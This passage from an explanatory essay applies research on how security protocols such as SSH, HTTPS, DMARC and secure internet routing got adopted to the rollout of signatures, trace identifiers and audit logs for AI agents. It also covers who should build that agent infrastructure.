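where M is the benefit at full adoption. Suppose M is 3 and the cost of joining is 2. Adoption pays only once about 33% of users have joined. If a subsidy cuts the cost to 1, the tipping point falls to about 9%. A penalty for staying out works in a similar way, but to move the very first user, who gains nothing from the network, it has to exceed the whole cost. A rule that reaches only the first third of users can therefore be enough, because the rest then have their own reasons to join.

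Ozment and Schechter list six ways to reach that point: requiring everyone to adopt the technology, requiring only some to adopt it, bundling it with something people want, starting inside large organisations, coordinating groups and subsidising the cost. Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for controlling remote computers, spread because an organisation could protect its own machines without waiting for anyone else. Trace identifiers have the same advantage. The lender that added case numbers to its agents' logs benefited at once, though no other company changed anything.

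Adoption can also stall when a requirement covers only some parties. Credit card companies made online merchants use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for secure websites, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone. A certificate then cost from $20 to almost $1,000. Let's Encrypt later removed that expense by issuing free certificates, a subsidy in Ozment and Schechter's terms.

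Authentication has an extra difficulty while adoption is low, because a receiver that accepts unsigned messages gains little and one that rejects them cuts off honest senders who haven't adopted it. Ozment and Schechter propose that adopters announce publicly, in a form nobody can forge, that they sign everything. Receivers can then reject unsigned messages sent in an adopter's name and still accept unsigned messages from everyone else. DMARC later added a similar announcement to email.

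This selective refusal would also work for AI content and agents. A newspaper could announce that all its photographs carry credentials, and a platform could then block unsigned pictures that claim to come from that newspaper. A factory could announce that its agents sign every order, so suppliers would refuse unsigned orders in its name. Each adopter gains protection immediately, whether or not others adopt. Selective refusal does not help with anonymous pictures or agents that claim no affiliation.

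A more relaxed approach is to use whatever protection both sides support. *Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) recommends authenticating when possible and encrypting even when authentication is unavailable. Two companies whose agents both support linked logs could start using them without waiting for the rest of the market. But *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) argues that optional security protocols have proved hard to deploy, partly because people misjudge how rare attacks are. If one unsigned order in 1,000 is fraudulent, warning staff about every unsigned order will produce 999 false alarms for each fraud caught, and they will soon ignore the warnings.

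A gatekeeper can phase in a requirement, as Chrome did with certificates. An online marketplace could first report missing signatures to the companies behind the agents, then refuse unsigned orders above $10,000, and finally refuse all unsigned orders that arrive through its API. Each stage would reveal mistakes while they affected few customers. The evidence for this approach comes from browsers and email, and no AI marketplace has yet shown that it can keep customers while refusing their agents.

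### Half a network can gain very little

Internet routing shows how much depends on who adopts a system and what they do with it, whereas Ozment and Schechter's formula treats all users as alike. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that tell one another which routes they offer. An attacker can falsely claim a direct connection to a victim and attract traffic meant for it. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) uses a map of 39,056 networks to simulate defences against this attack.

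The networks in the simulation already used a simpler defence, which confirms that a destination has the right to use its addresses. The new defence also verified the route, but only if every network along the route had adopted it. An adopter therefore had to keep accepting unverified routes or lose contact with much of the internet. It also had to decide whether to prefer a verified route over one that was cheaper or shorter.

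Even without the new defence, at least 60% of networks on average would choose the genuine route during an attack. The table shows the highest that share could reach under any pattern of adoption, and what 100 network operators said they would do. The remaining operators did not answer.

| Where operators rank security | Operators who chose this | Highest possible share of networks that avoid the attack |
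|---|---|---|
| Above cost and route length | 10% | About 100% |
| Below cost but above route length | 20% | 89% |
| Below cost and route length | 41% | 75% |

Under the most popular policy, the new defence could therefore add at most 15 percentage points. Lychev and colleagues also simulated adoption by half of all networks, including the largest ones. The share that avoided attacks rose by about 24 points when networks ranked security first, but much less under the other two policies. Under those policies, even networks with a verified route would abandon it for a false one that looked cheaper or shorter.

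Starting with medium-sized providers worked better than starting with the largest networks. When the 13 largest networks and their smallest customers adopted the system, about 20% of all networks were covered, but the gain was below 0.2 percentage points unless networks put security first when choosing routes. Other networks usually pay to reach the largest ones, so they are especially likely to choose a false route that seems cheaper. When 13 medium-sized providers and their smallest customers adopted the system instead, the gain was still only about one percentage point.

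Partial adoption could cause harm. In one example, a provider that adopted the system switched to a longer verified route. A Polish customer that had not adopted it then took the attacker's false route because it appeared shorter. Such cases were less common than those in which adoption protected others.

The map dates from 2012, and a simulation cannot predict how individual operators would react to an attack. But the result has a clear parallel in AI oversight. If a purchasing agent prefers signed offers but accepts any unsigned offer that costs less, a fraudster can win the sale by lowering the price. A company that adopts signatures should also decide in advance when it will reject a better offer that is unsigned.

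### Giving the work to a few companies

Lychev and colleagues found an easy way to include small networks. About 85% of networks carry no traffic for others. These could use a lighter version of the system, in which they announce their own routes securely but do not verify anyone else's, or their provider could send the secure announcements for them. In simulations, protection hardly changed. Certificate authorities did something similar for website owners by embedding timestamps in the certificates they issued.

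Companies that host AI agents could do the same for their customers. A host could sign each request, pass on trace identifiers and protect the logs by default, so that a shop with three employees would not need to set anything up. But one mistake at a large host would affect thousands of businesses, and customers could find it hard to leave if their agents' identities and records stayed with the host.

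In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems that agents need. People are more likely to use an agent if they can limit its spending or undo its mistakes, and websites want to admit useful agents while blocking harmful ones. OpenAI, Amazon and Cloudflare were early adopters of signed requests, which supports Chan's view.

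The argument is weaker for systems that mainly protect other people. Chan points out that customers seldom choose an agent for its effect on risks to society. Companies therefore have less reason to build systems that pool anonymous data from many firms to spot widespread failures, or that can pause agents in an emergency. Joint audit logs probably have the same problem. They would help the factory and the supplier after a bad order, but the purchasing firm would be paying for records that might prove it was at fault.

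Chan also doubts that private systems will always be secure, treat all agents fairly or work with one another. A company that filters web traffic could secretly exempt certain agents, and a marketplace could refuse to let a business take its agent's reputation elsewhere. For now, Chan thinks the only area where governments clearly need to act is official identity checks, which depend on government systems. Otherwise, they should watch for problems and be ready to set standards or regulate. Users might also avoid government-built infrastructure for fear of surveillance or censorship.

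Chan suggests that consumer agencies test new agent systems for fairness, which could help with that monitoring. An agency could send identical requests from a well-known company's agent and a newcomer's, then compare how often each gets through. A gatekeeper could also publish its rules, tell companies why it refused their agents and let them appeal to someone outside its own business.

Exempting small companies would spare them the cost, but fraudsters would then know which companies to use, as they did when old phone networks were exempt. Requiring a signature only for certain actions, such as placing a large order but not reading a public page, would spare small developers much of the cost without creating a class of exempt companies.
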